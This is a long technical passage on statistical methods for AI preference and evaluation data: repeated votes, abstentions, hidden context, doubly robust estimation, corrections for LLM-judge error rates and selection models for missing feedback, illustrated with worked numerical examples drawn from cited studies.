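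Another experiment tested whether the data were sufficient to identify the right decision. It used 360 questions in three equal groups. The right decision was to average the votes in the first group (τ and α both 0.02), to personalise in the second (τ = 0.35) and to ask for more information in the third (α = 0.35). Each question had 512 ordinary votes, between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated answers, and the same number of votes with an abstain option. The researchers ran the experiment 250 times.

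With ordinary votes alone, the rule always recommended averaging, so by design it was right for a third of the questions. A rule that uses only repeats or only abstentions can give only two of the three recommendations, so it can't be right for more than two thirds. Only a rule that uses both could identify when each of the three recommendations is right.

Even with 64 repeats per question, the standard error on τ is about 0.12, so roughly 15% of questions with a true τ of 0.02 would have estimates above the paper's threshold of 0.15 for personalising. The paper also gives sample sizes that guarantee the right decision on every question with a chosen probability. For 95% probability across these 360 questions, the formulas give about 20,000 repeated pairs, 81,000 ordinary votes and 1,300 votes with an abstain option per question. These guarantees are conservative, but almost every real pair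 of responses gets only one vote.

A more realistic goal is to estimate the average τ for a type of prompt, such as medical questions. The formula for τ is a difference between two rates, so an analyst can average each rate over many questions. If 1,000 questions each go to two new people, one of whom answers twice, the standard error of the average τ is at most 0.045. This estimate would show whether persistent disagreement is common in medical questions, but not which questions cause it.

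### When the coin is not fair

Saravanan and colleagues point out that the fair coin is the most favourable assumption for forced choices. People without a preference may instead click the first response, the longer one or the one with better formatting. If we know nothing about how they choose, the observed votes can differ from μ by as much as α in either direction.

Suppose again that the win rate is 70%, and that we know 20% of people have no preference. If they all click A, then 50% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, so μ is 0.2. If they all click B, then 70% prefer A and 10% prefer B, so μ is 0.6. If they choose by flipping a fair coin, μ is 0.4, but any μ from 0.2 to 0.6 fits the votes.

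If α is also unknown, μ can be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7. At the lower end, 30% prefer B, and the other 70% have no preference but click A. A forced vote from someone without a preference is in effect a missing value that has been filled in, so the range is wide for the same reason as worst-case bounds on missing votes.

Showing the responses in random order removes part of the problem. If people without a preference always click the response on the left, random order makes them equally likely to choose either response. It doesn't correct for a habit of clicking the longer response. Someone with that habit would also give the same answer twice, so repeating the question would make them appear to firmly prefer the longer response.

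Forced choices can also distort tests of automated judges, which are language models that rate other models' responses. Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choices with a format in which people mark every answer they consider reasonable. They prove that forced choices can't reveal what people would have marked unless each possible combination of answers has its own option, such as "maybe" for someone who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable.

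Guerdan and colleagues studied a dataset of comments in which one label combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". They didn't know what share of the people choosing this label would also have accepted "toxic", so they treated that share as a sensitivity parameter. Of five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 best matched human decisions about which comments to filter as long as the share was 20% or less. At 30%, it matched only 55% of decisions, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. Sonnet still ranked first on the usual measure of agreement, which depends only on the forced choices. The breakdown value for choosing Sonnet therefore lies between 20% and 30%.

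### Majority choice and average benefit

Even if we knew μ, τ and α exactly, we wouldn't know how much people gain from the response they prefer, so the majority's choice can have the lower average benefit. If 60% of people gain 1 unit from getting A instead of B, and 40% gain 3 units from getting B instead of A, A can win the vote although its average gain is 0.6, against 1.2 for B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces this problem to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's votes but isn't an input to the reward model. Unlike a hidden confounder, hidden context need not affect which responses people see, so it can cause trouble even when a developer assigns responses at random.

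Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when all pairs of responses are equally common, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes each response would win against the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. In the Pell Grant example it doesn't, because family income matters far more for information about the grant than for other advice.

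Average benefit isn't always a better goal than the Borda count, which gives extreme preferences less weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Votes can mislead about average benefit even when voters are inconsistent, although the strength of a preference then leaves a trace in the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who gains 1 unit from A chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who gains 3 units from B chooses A only 5% of the time. In the example above, A's win rate would fall to 46%, and the majority would agree with the average. But single anonymous votes don't generally allow us to read this trace. Suppose A wins 55% of votes, and consider two populations:

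| Population | A's win rate | Average benefit of A over B | Choose A both times if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 55% of the time | 55% | +0.20 | 30% |
| 60% of people choose A 90% of the time, 40% choose it 2.5% of the time | 55% | −0.15 | 49% |

The benefits in the table are averages of each person's log-odds of choosing A. The two populations produce the same votes, but A is better on average in one and worse in the other.

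Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that no method can always learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous votes when there are at least two responses and two types of user. This holds for any continuous formula linking rewards to choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for people who always choose what benefits them more.

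Shirali and colleagues focus on the average for a technical reason as well as an ethical one. We can't detect from votes whether a constant has been added to all of one person's rewards. Adding one doesn't change how a weighted average ranks responses, but it may change the ranking under a rule such as maximising the reward of the worst-off person.

In one example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for both long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of votes against either alternative, so a model trained on enough data learns to write medium summaries, which few people are enthusiastic about.

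The ranking from votes can also depend on which alternatives people see, as in the earlier example of cyclic preferences. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change which option came first.

If the data record which votes came from the same person, two answers from each person are enough to estimate the variance between people in the probability of choosing A, which is τ/4 in Saravanan and colleagues' notation. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct direct preference optimisation, but the correction is approximate.

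They also describe a method that learns the optimal policy exactly under the Bradley–Terry model. It needs a vote from every type of user on every comparison and uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. In a test with three simulated types, a reward model trained on unanimous votes agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of comparisons, compared with 89.6% for standard training. Discarding the disagreements is wasteful, but they prove that with more than three types, no method of this kind can learn the optimal policy without doing so.

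### How many repeats a ranking needs

Two answers per person separate the populations in the table above, but other pairs would still look identical. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculated how many repeats are enough to rank models by average benefit. They assume each person's choices on each task follow the Bradley–Terry model. If a person chooses A over B with probability p, the benefit of A over B for that person is log(p/(1 − p))/β, where β is known and measures how closely choices follow benefits.

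If each person answers d times, the probability of any sequence of answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. The data therefore determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to the d-th power. The log-odds are not a polynomial in p, so two populations can have the same averages and still rank the models in opposite orders. The largest difference that can go undetected shrinks exponentially as d grows.

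The same mathematics suggests an estimator, because the log-odds equal an infinite sum:

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The k-th term compares the probability that A wins k times in a row with the probability that B does, so d repeats are enough to estimate the first d terms without bias. If benefits differ by at most 1 and β is 1, leaving out the remaining terms causes an error of at most 0.07 with 5 repeats, 0.009 with 10 and 0.0002 with 20.

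The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. Each time Δ halves, their methods need a fixed number of extra repeats, while a simpler method, which estimates each person's benefit within the allowed range and averages the results, needs about four times as many repeats as before. The simpler method's errors don't cancel out, because an estimate for someone at the top of the range can be too low but not too high.

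Most people don't have to answer many times. One method randomly chooses how many repeats to use for each person and task, and gives the rarer long sequences more weight. In simulations with five models, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average. But the number of people and tasks still has to grow with 1/Δ², so repeats don't remove the need for a large sample.

Existing data fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and the votes were generally on different comparisons. For their test based on Arena data, they had to simulate the repeated answers from scores fitted to 30 groups of prompts.

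The required number of repeats also depends heavily on β. At β = 1, a person with the strongest possible preference chooses the better model only 73% of the time. At β = 4, they choose it 98% of the time, and the error from leaving out later terms can still be 0.19 after 20 repeats. If people always make the same choice, repeats contain no information about how strong their preferences are. In the example where 40% of people gain 3 units from B, those people would choose B every time, just as they would if they gained 1 unit.

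A more basic difficulty is that β must be known and the same for everyone. A person who chooses B 95% of the time gains about 3 units from it if β is 1, but only about 1 unit if β is 3. Repeating the question can't show whether someone cares a lot or reads carefully. Asking people to rate how much they benefit would measure strength more directly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary regression on such ratings recovers the average. However, this approach assumes that one person's rating of 3 means the same as another's.

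## Filling gaps that the recorded data can explain

Repeated questions and abstain buttons reveal more about people who answer, but most chatbot users never rate anything. If their ratings are missing at random, these users have the same tastes, on average, as raters with the same recorded characteristics. An analyst can then estimate the missing ratings from the observed ones.

### Weighting, imputation and the doubly robust estimator

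Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 responses, half to coding requests and half to casual chat. Users rate 20% of the coding responses and 5% of the chat responses:

| Topic | Responses | Ratings | Positive ratings | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Chat | 5,000 | 250 | 150 | 60% |

The raw average is 950/1,250, or 76%. It overstates satisfaction because four fifths of the ratings come from coding, where users are happier.

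Inverse-propensity weighting multiplies each rating by the number of responses it has to represent. Let R be 1 if the user rated a response and 0 otherwise, let Y be 1 for a positive rating and 0 for a negative one, and let e(x) be the propensity for a rating given the recorded facts x. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ R × Y / e(x).

A coding rating gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and a chat rating a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. The result is (800 × 5 + 150 × 20) / 10,000 = 70%.

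Regression imputation predicts a rating for every response instead. If m(x) is the predicted share of positive ratings given x, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ m(x).

Here m(x) is 80% for coding and 60% for chat, so the average is again 70%.

The two methods agree because the only recorded fact is the topic. Real conversations differ in thousands of ways, so e(x) and m(x) have to come from statistical models, and either model can be wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both:

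(1/n) Σ [m(x) + R × (Y − m(x)) / e(x)].

The doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction, then corrects it using the weighted errors on rated responses. Suppose the analyst ignores the topic and predicts 76% for both coding and chat. Coding ratings turn out 4 points higher than predicted and chat ratings 16 points lower. With the right weights, the average correction is (4 − 16)/2 = −6 points, which brings the estimate back to 70%. If the predictions are right but the propensities are wrong, the errors average zero within each topic, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

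| | Right propensities | Same propensity (12.5%) everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 70% | 70% |
| Same prediction (76%) everywhere | 70% | 76% |

The estimator also helps when both models are slightly wrong, because its bias depends on the product of their errors. If the predictions are 4 points too high and the estimated propensities are 10% too high, the doubly robust estimate is off by about 0.4 points, compared with 4 points for imputation alone and more than 6 for weighting alone.

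Correction makes the estimate less precise. The standard error rises from 1.2 points for the raw average to 1.7, because 250 chat ratings carry half the weight. Very low propensities reduce precision further. If users rated only 0.1% of chats, five ratings would represent 5,000 responses, and changing one of them would move the estimate by 10 points.

All three methods assume that chat users who leave no rating are as satisfied as those who do. If satisfaction affects who rates, even perfect models of the recorded data give the wrong answer.

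### When one user gives many ratings

The standard errors above treat ratings as independent, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. For such data, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, keep the formula above for the doubly robust estimator but calculate its uncertainty differently.

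Write φ for one response's term in the doubly robust formula, the part inside the square brackets. If user g received n_g responses and θ is the overall estimate, the cluster-robust variance of θ is

(1/n²) Σ_g [(sum of φ over user g's responses)² − n_g² θ²].

Adding up each user's terms before squaring the total accounts for any correlation between those terms. Suppose the 10,000 responses in the example went to 1,000 users, ten each, and any two terms from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the 95% interval widens from 70% ± 3.3 points to 70% ± 4.5.

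Earlier theory generally required a fixed limit on the number of responses per user. Zeng and colleagues let this number grow with the dataset, as long as no single user dominates. They also show that extra responses from the same user can add a lot of precision when that user's responses are only weakly related.

In their simulations, only the cluster-robust intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. A second set of simulations covered conversations in which earlier turns affect whether a user rates later ones. Estimates were more accurate when the models included a summary of the earlier turns rather than only the current turn. For a chatbot, the summary could be a numerical representation of the last few exchanges.

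The researchers then used the OpenAssistant dataset, which has 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversation trees, with human scores for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They deleted some of the scores at random, with probabilities that depended on recorded facts such as the text and the language, and tried to estimate the true averages. Intervals computed from the remaining scores alone did not contain those averages. The doubly robust estimates were closer, although for humour only the cluster-robust interval contained the true average, and the interval that assumed independence excluded it.

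This is a good test of the calculations but not of the missing-at-random assumption, which was true by design. For real data, Zeng and colleagues suggest using the robustness value to judge how strong an unrecorded influence would need to be to change the result.

### Learning from clicks, copies and upvotes

The same weights can help train a reward model. In *CausalRM* (2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues use user feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes instead of paid annotation. This feedback is cheap, but some of it is mistaken, and users are more likely to give it when they feel strongly about a response.

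CausalRM deals with the second problem by estimating the probability that each response receives feedback, called the propensity, and weighting each training example by the inverse of that probability. It deals with mistakes in the labels by modeling how they arise and adjusting the training loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, so that on average it equals the loss from error-free labels.

A simple case shows how such an adjustment can work. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong in each direction. For each example, the adjusted loss is

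(0.9 × loss for the recorded label − 0.1 × loss for the opposite label) / 0.8.

When the true label is positive, 90% of examples are recorded as positive and 10% as negative. The average adjusted loss over these examples equals the unadjusted loss for a positive label. The adjustment requires the error rates, and if the analyst gets them wrong, some bias remains.

Wang and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, after using the reward model to train language models. These large gains don't show that the weights remove all the bias from voluntary feedback. The weights work if the recorded prompt and response explain why some cases get more feedback than others, but not if two people see the same response and the one who dislikes it is more likely to react.

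In the earlier example, people who prefer B vote twice as often as people who prefer A. If the recorded facts didn't distinguish the two groups, every vote would get the same weight, and A's win rate would stay at 43% instead of rising to the true 60%.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another problem, which arises when clicks and copies are used as feedback. Copying an answer suggests that the user liked it, but not copying it doesn't show that the user disliked it. Some kinds of answer also attract more feedback than others. Suppose half of the code and half of the explanations are good, and users copy 30% of the good code, 5% of the good explanations and nothing bad. Then 41% of the uncopied code and 49% of the uncopied explanations are good. Treating every uncopied answer as a failure would therefore teach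 a reward model to undervalue good answers, especially explanations.

### What double robustness means for alignment

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to choosing a policy. Their data contain prompts, pairs of responses from a reference policy, and a vote on each pair. They want to know how often people would prefer a new policy's responses to the reference policy's.

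One way to find out is to fit a preference model, such as Bradley–Terry, and use it to predict votes on the new policy's responses. Another is to reweight the existing votes, giving each response y the weight π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and corrects them with weighted errors, as before.

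Suppose the reference policy gives formal answers 80% of the time, the new policy does so 40% of the time, and people prefer an informal answer to a formal one 70% of the time. They are evenly split when both answers have the same style. The new policy's true win rate is

0.4 × (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%) + 0.6 × (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%) = 58%.

A preference model that ignores style would predict 50%. The doubly robust estimator corrects this to 58% if the analyst knows how often the reference policy was formal. If the analyst wrongly believes it was formal half the time, weighting alone gives 45%, but the doubly robust estimator still gives 58% as long as the preference model is right. If the preference model ignores style and the analyst also has this wrong belief, the doubly robust estimator gives 51%.

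This protection is useful because both models are often doubtful. Real votes may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and public datasets often contain responses from several language models whose probabilities nobody recorded.

But the weights can become extreme. If the new policy makes each of 200 successive word fragments 5% more likely, the whole response gets a weight of about 17,000. Xu and colleagues therefore limit the weights during training. This makes training more stable, but the estimator can no longer fully correct a wrong preference model.

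A doubly robust estimator allows one of its two models to be wrong, but it still needs its causal assumptions to hold, so it gives no protection against hidden confounding. Xu and colleagues assume that the reference policy generates both responses from the prompt alone, so nothing else about the user can influence which responses appear. In the earlier example of medical experts, if expertise is unrecorded, a preference model that fits the votes perfectly predicts the biased win rate of 72% instead of the true 60%. The model's errors average zero, so the estimator doesn't correct the bias.

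### Correcting an AI judge

A language model can also judge the responses that no human rated, which resembles imputation with the model's judgments as the predictions. These judgments are easy to collect but imperfect, so an analyst needs to know how often they differ from human choices.

Sensitivity, written q₁, is the share of comparisons with a human preference for A in which the judge also chooses A. Specificity, q₀, is the equivalent share for B. If θ is A's win rate among humans, the judge chooses A correctly in a share θq₁ of comparisons and wrongly in a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The judge's reported win rate is therefore

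p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It requires q₁ + q₀ to exceed 1, meaning the judge must do better than chance.

Suppose a judge reports that A wins 62% of comparisons. If we know only that its sensitivity is between 0.75 and 0.90 and its specificity between 0.70 and 0.85, we can calculate θ at the extremes:

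| | Specificity 0.70 | Specificity 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.75 | 71% | 78% |
| Sensitivity 0.90 | 53% | 63% |

The true win rate is between about 53% and 78%, so A has a majority throughout this range. The rate is lowest when the judge is good at recognising A's wins but often reports B's wins as A's, because many reported wins are then false. If the judge had reported 58%, the lower limit would be 47%, and A might not have a majority.

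These are bounds with the two error rates as sensitivity parameters. Narrowing them requires better information about the judge, not more verdicts from it.

### How many human labels a judge can save

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the LLM judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of cases with both human and AI labels. Its confidence intervals reflect sampling error in both the judge's verdicts and the calibration set.

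The method was tested on the win rates of six models in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes as the truth. Each of 100 trials used a tenth of the votes for calibration and hid the rest. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction removed most of the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

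With so much uncertainty, it may be better to use the human labels directly. Suppose an analyst has 200 of them, split equally between wins for A and wins for B, and uses them to estimate the judge's sensitivity at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.70. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected win rate of 53% has a margin of error of about 9 points. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen comparisons instead, the win rate in those labels would have a margin of about 7 points, and the analyst wouldn't need a judge.

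Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even at a win rate of 50%, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

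*Noisy but Valid* by Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) presents a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. To see how much performance is lost when the judge's error rates are unknown, they compared it with an ideal "oracle" test for which those rates are known. Every practical method fell well short of the oracle.

A similar test for a win rate shows why. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 reports a win rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%. If we knew these error rates exactly and had 10,000 verdicts, a reported rate of 61% would be enough to conclude, at the 5% level, that the true rate is above 50%. If we had to estimate the error rates from 100 human-labeled wins and 100 human-labeled losses, the reported rate would have to be almost 65%.

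### Calibration sets that don't match

Prediction-powered inference instead takes the average human label in the calibration set and adds the judge's average on all cases minus its average on the calibration set. If the calibration set is a random sample, this is a special case of the doubly robust estimator in which every case has the same known probability of getting a human label.

The two corrections fail under different conditions. Suppose an analyst reuses an old calibration set in which A won 30% of comparisons, but A now wins 70%. With the error rates above, the judge picks A in 48% of the old comparisons and 72% of the new ones. Prediction-powered inference gives 30 + (72 − 48) = 54%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.72 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 70%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula because it requires only the judge's error rates, not the win rate, to stay the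 same.

But error rates can change too, especially from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
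|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. When both models have the same error rates, the formula divides the raw difference by q₁ + q₀ − 1, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J. For a judge that is better than chance, J is between 0 and 1, so the correction can enlarge a difference but cannot reverse its sign.

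Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for the two models avoided a confident mistake, but dividing by Gemma's J, which was close to zero, made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, relies more on the human labels when the judge's verdicts are uninformative. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value.

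Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a good reason not to share error rates. The lack of a clear difference is weaker evidence for sharing them, because in mathematics the interval for the difference included zero and the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen.

Collecting a fresh random sample of human labels for each model avoids the mismatch but requires more labelling. Volunteers' votes are not such a sample, so a judge calibrated on them predicts only how such volunteers would vote.

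### Limiting the judge's error rates

Error rates estimated from few human labels can be far from the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this problem with constrained maximum likelihood. They estimate the error rates and the quantity of interest together, choosing the values that make all the observed labels most probable while keeping the error rates within limits.

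The limits on the judge's sensitivity come from the human labels. Suppose people prefer A in 50 labelled comparisons and the judge agrees in 42 of them. The method's usual 75% interval then restricts sensitivity to between about 77% and 89%. More labels would make the interval narrower.

These limits are meant to prevent extreme estimates, unlike those that gave the range of 53% to 78%. A 75% interval leaves out the true error rate about a quarter of the time, so it can't support a credible bound. The method returns a single number that is slightly biased but varies less between samples.

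On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier approaches. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, a 9% reduction has the same effect as about 10% more labels. Setting separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

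The paper's theory covers the simpler case of fixing the error rates at assumed values. If those values are wrong, collecting more data does not remove the bias, so an unconstrained method does better with enough data. When failures are rare, the rate at which the judge wrongly flags good responses matters most. If 5% of responses are failures, a small error in the assumed value of this rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed rate at which the judge catches real failures.

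### Errors that judges share

Developers often combine several judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. If 11 judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 99% of the time. But if all of them prefer a long, worse answer to a short, better one in the same 15% of comparisons, the majority can't be right more than 85% of the time, however many judges vote.

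Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) developed CARE to separate quality from such shared influences without human labels. It assumes that each judge's score reflects the response's true quality and a few hidden factors, such as a taste for length or formal language. Zhao and colleagues call these factors confounders, although they needn't affect which responses people see.

One version, CARE-SVD, starts from the correlations between judges. It distinguishes links between particular judges, which might come from similar training, from patterns that affect many judges. It treats the strongest shared pattern as quality and the others as confounders. A second version, CARE-Tensor, divides the judges into three groups whose scores should be independent once the hidden factors are known, and uses patterns across all three groups to estimate those factors.

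The researchers tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 judges, all fairly small models. On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD was more accurate than every alternative. The largest reported gain was on UltraFeedback, where its error was 26.8% lower than majority voting's and about 8% lower than the best alternative's.

The results for preferences and classifications depended more on the version:

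| Dataset | Majority vote | Best earlier method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| SHP (preferences from Reddit) | 62.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarisation | 60.0% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

On SHP, CARE-SVD was 15 points less accurate than CARE-Tensor and did worse than a majority vote. Without human labels, a developer may not know which version to choose. Even the better version agreed with human votes in only 58% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, so this group of judges is a poor substitute for people there.

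CARE made judges harder to fool. When a response contained only the words "Thought process:", a majority of judges accepted it as correct 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. CARE-Tensor still accepted the phrase "Step by step" 39% of the time, compared with 57% for the majority.

The main difficulty is deciding which hidden factor is quality. If the judges agree more about length than about quality, the strongest pattern in their scores will reflect length. Scores alone can't show which factor is quality, because judges who share a bias towards long answers can produce the same scores as accurate judges in a world where people prefer long answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when it is in doubt.

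## Modelling feedback that depends on the unseen preference

When ratings are missing not at random, weighting and imputation fail, and the analyst has to model how the preference affects the decision to respond.

Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's social chat models often ignored an early reply that asked for clarification, then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups, with the absence of a thumbs-up as a negative example, favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the activity instead of judging the reply. Meta therefore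 used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Some of these biases may still be compatible with feedback missing at random. A chat log shows the turn number and usually the activity, so an analyst can adjust for both, but any effect of the preference itself would remain.

Annotators also abstain selectively. In *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026) analysed 2,999 consumer complaints that ten people were each asked to classify, with the option to abstain. The annotators answered 97.2% of the time on the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a statistical classifier, and 82.7% on the hardest tenth. Individual annotators' response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%.

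These figures concern the difficulty of a classification task, not preferences. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume that, given a complaint's text, the chance of an answer doesn't depend on the unseen category. Labels are therefore missing at random in their model, but an abstention still suggests a hard case. If annotators skip close preference comparisons in the same way, a high abstention rate suggests a win rate near 50%. It can't show which response is ahead, because a 60–40 split is as close as a 40–60 split.

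The practical gain from this information was small. In simulations, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan gave extra weight to items where an answer or an abstention would itself be informative. This had a statistically clear benefit in only one of the settings they tried, where it reduced the rate of avoidable classification errors by 23%, or about 0.01 percentage points.

### Selection models and pattern-mixture models

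Let Y be 1 if a person prefers A, and let R be 1 if the person votes. There are two standard ways to describe preferences and voting together:

selection model: P(Y, R) = P(Y) × P(R | Y)

pattern-mixture model: P(Y, R) = P(R) × P(Y | R)

A selection model describes everyone's preferences and adds a rule for who votes. A pattern-mixture model describes voters and non-voters separately, with an assumption about how their preferences differ.

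In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons, 6,000 produced votes and 57% of the votes favoured A. The odds that a voter prefers A are 0.57/0.43, or 1.33. A simple pattern-mixture model assumes that the odds for non-voters are δ times as high. The share of non-voters who prefer A is then

q = 1.33δ / (1 + 1.33δ),

and A's overall win rate is 0.342 + 0.4q, as before.

| δ | Non-voters who prefer A | A's overall win rate | Odds of voting, A's supporters relative to B's |
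|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 44.2% | 4 |
| 0.49 | 39% | 50.0% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 57% | 57.0% | 1 |
| 2 | 73% | 63.2% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 84% | 67.9% | 0.25 |

A loses its majority when δ falls below about 0.49. If the analyst applies the same δ separately to programming and casual chat, the breakdown value rises to about 0.73, because most silent users are in casual chat, where A is less popular.

The last column describes the same populations with a selection model. By Bayes' rule, δ equals the odds that a supporter of B votes divided by the same odds for a supporter of A. If A's win rate is exactly 50%, then 68.4% of A's supporters and 51.6% of B's supporters vote, so their odds of voting differ by a factor of about 2.

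With a yes-or-no preference, the choice between the two models therefore depends mainly on what the analyst knows. A pattern-mixture model suits an analyst with evidence about silent users' tastes, such as an old survey, while a selection model suits one who knows how readily annoyed users complain. Neither model can estimate δ from the votes, because every positive value fits them equally well. As δ approaches zero or infinity, the win rate approaches the worst-case bounds of 34.2% and 74.2%.

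### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman's model, published in 1979, estimates the link between preferences and responses from the data. It has one equation for the outcome and one for selection:

score = xβ + ε

a person responds if zγ + u > 0

Here x and z are recorded facts, β and γ are their effects, and ε and u are unrecorded influences. The model assumes that ε and u follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that u has a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is negative, people who are unusually keen to respond tend to give low scores. The average score among respondents is

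xβ + ρσλ,

where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The number λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the response rate and falls to zero as that rate approaches 100%.

Suppose users rate an assistant on a slider from 0 to 100, and a random half of them get a reminder. Without the reminder, 10% respond and their average score is 50. With it, 30% respond and their average is 54. The values of λ at these response rates are 1.75 and 1.16, so if μ is the average score among all users,

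50 = μ + 1.75ρσ and 54 = μ + 1.16ρσ.

The solution is ρσ ≈ −6.7 and μ ≈ 62. The estimate of μ is higher than both observed averages because the reluctant users whom the reminder brought in were more satisfied than the eager ones.

This calculation needs the reminder to affect who responds but not how satisfied people are. Econometricians call this an exclusion restriction, because the reminder appears in the selection equation but not in the outcome equation. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the restriction holds, because a reminder could irritate people and make them less satisfied.

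The calculation also relies on the normal distribution to extrapolate from a 30% response rate to 100%. If the average score instead rose linearly, by 2 points for every 10 percentage points of response, it would reach 68 at full response. Data from two response rates can't show which assumption is right. Without either assumption, the scores from users who got the reminder show only that the average over all users is between 16 and 86.

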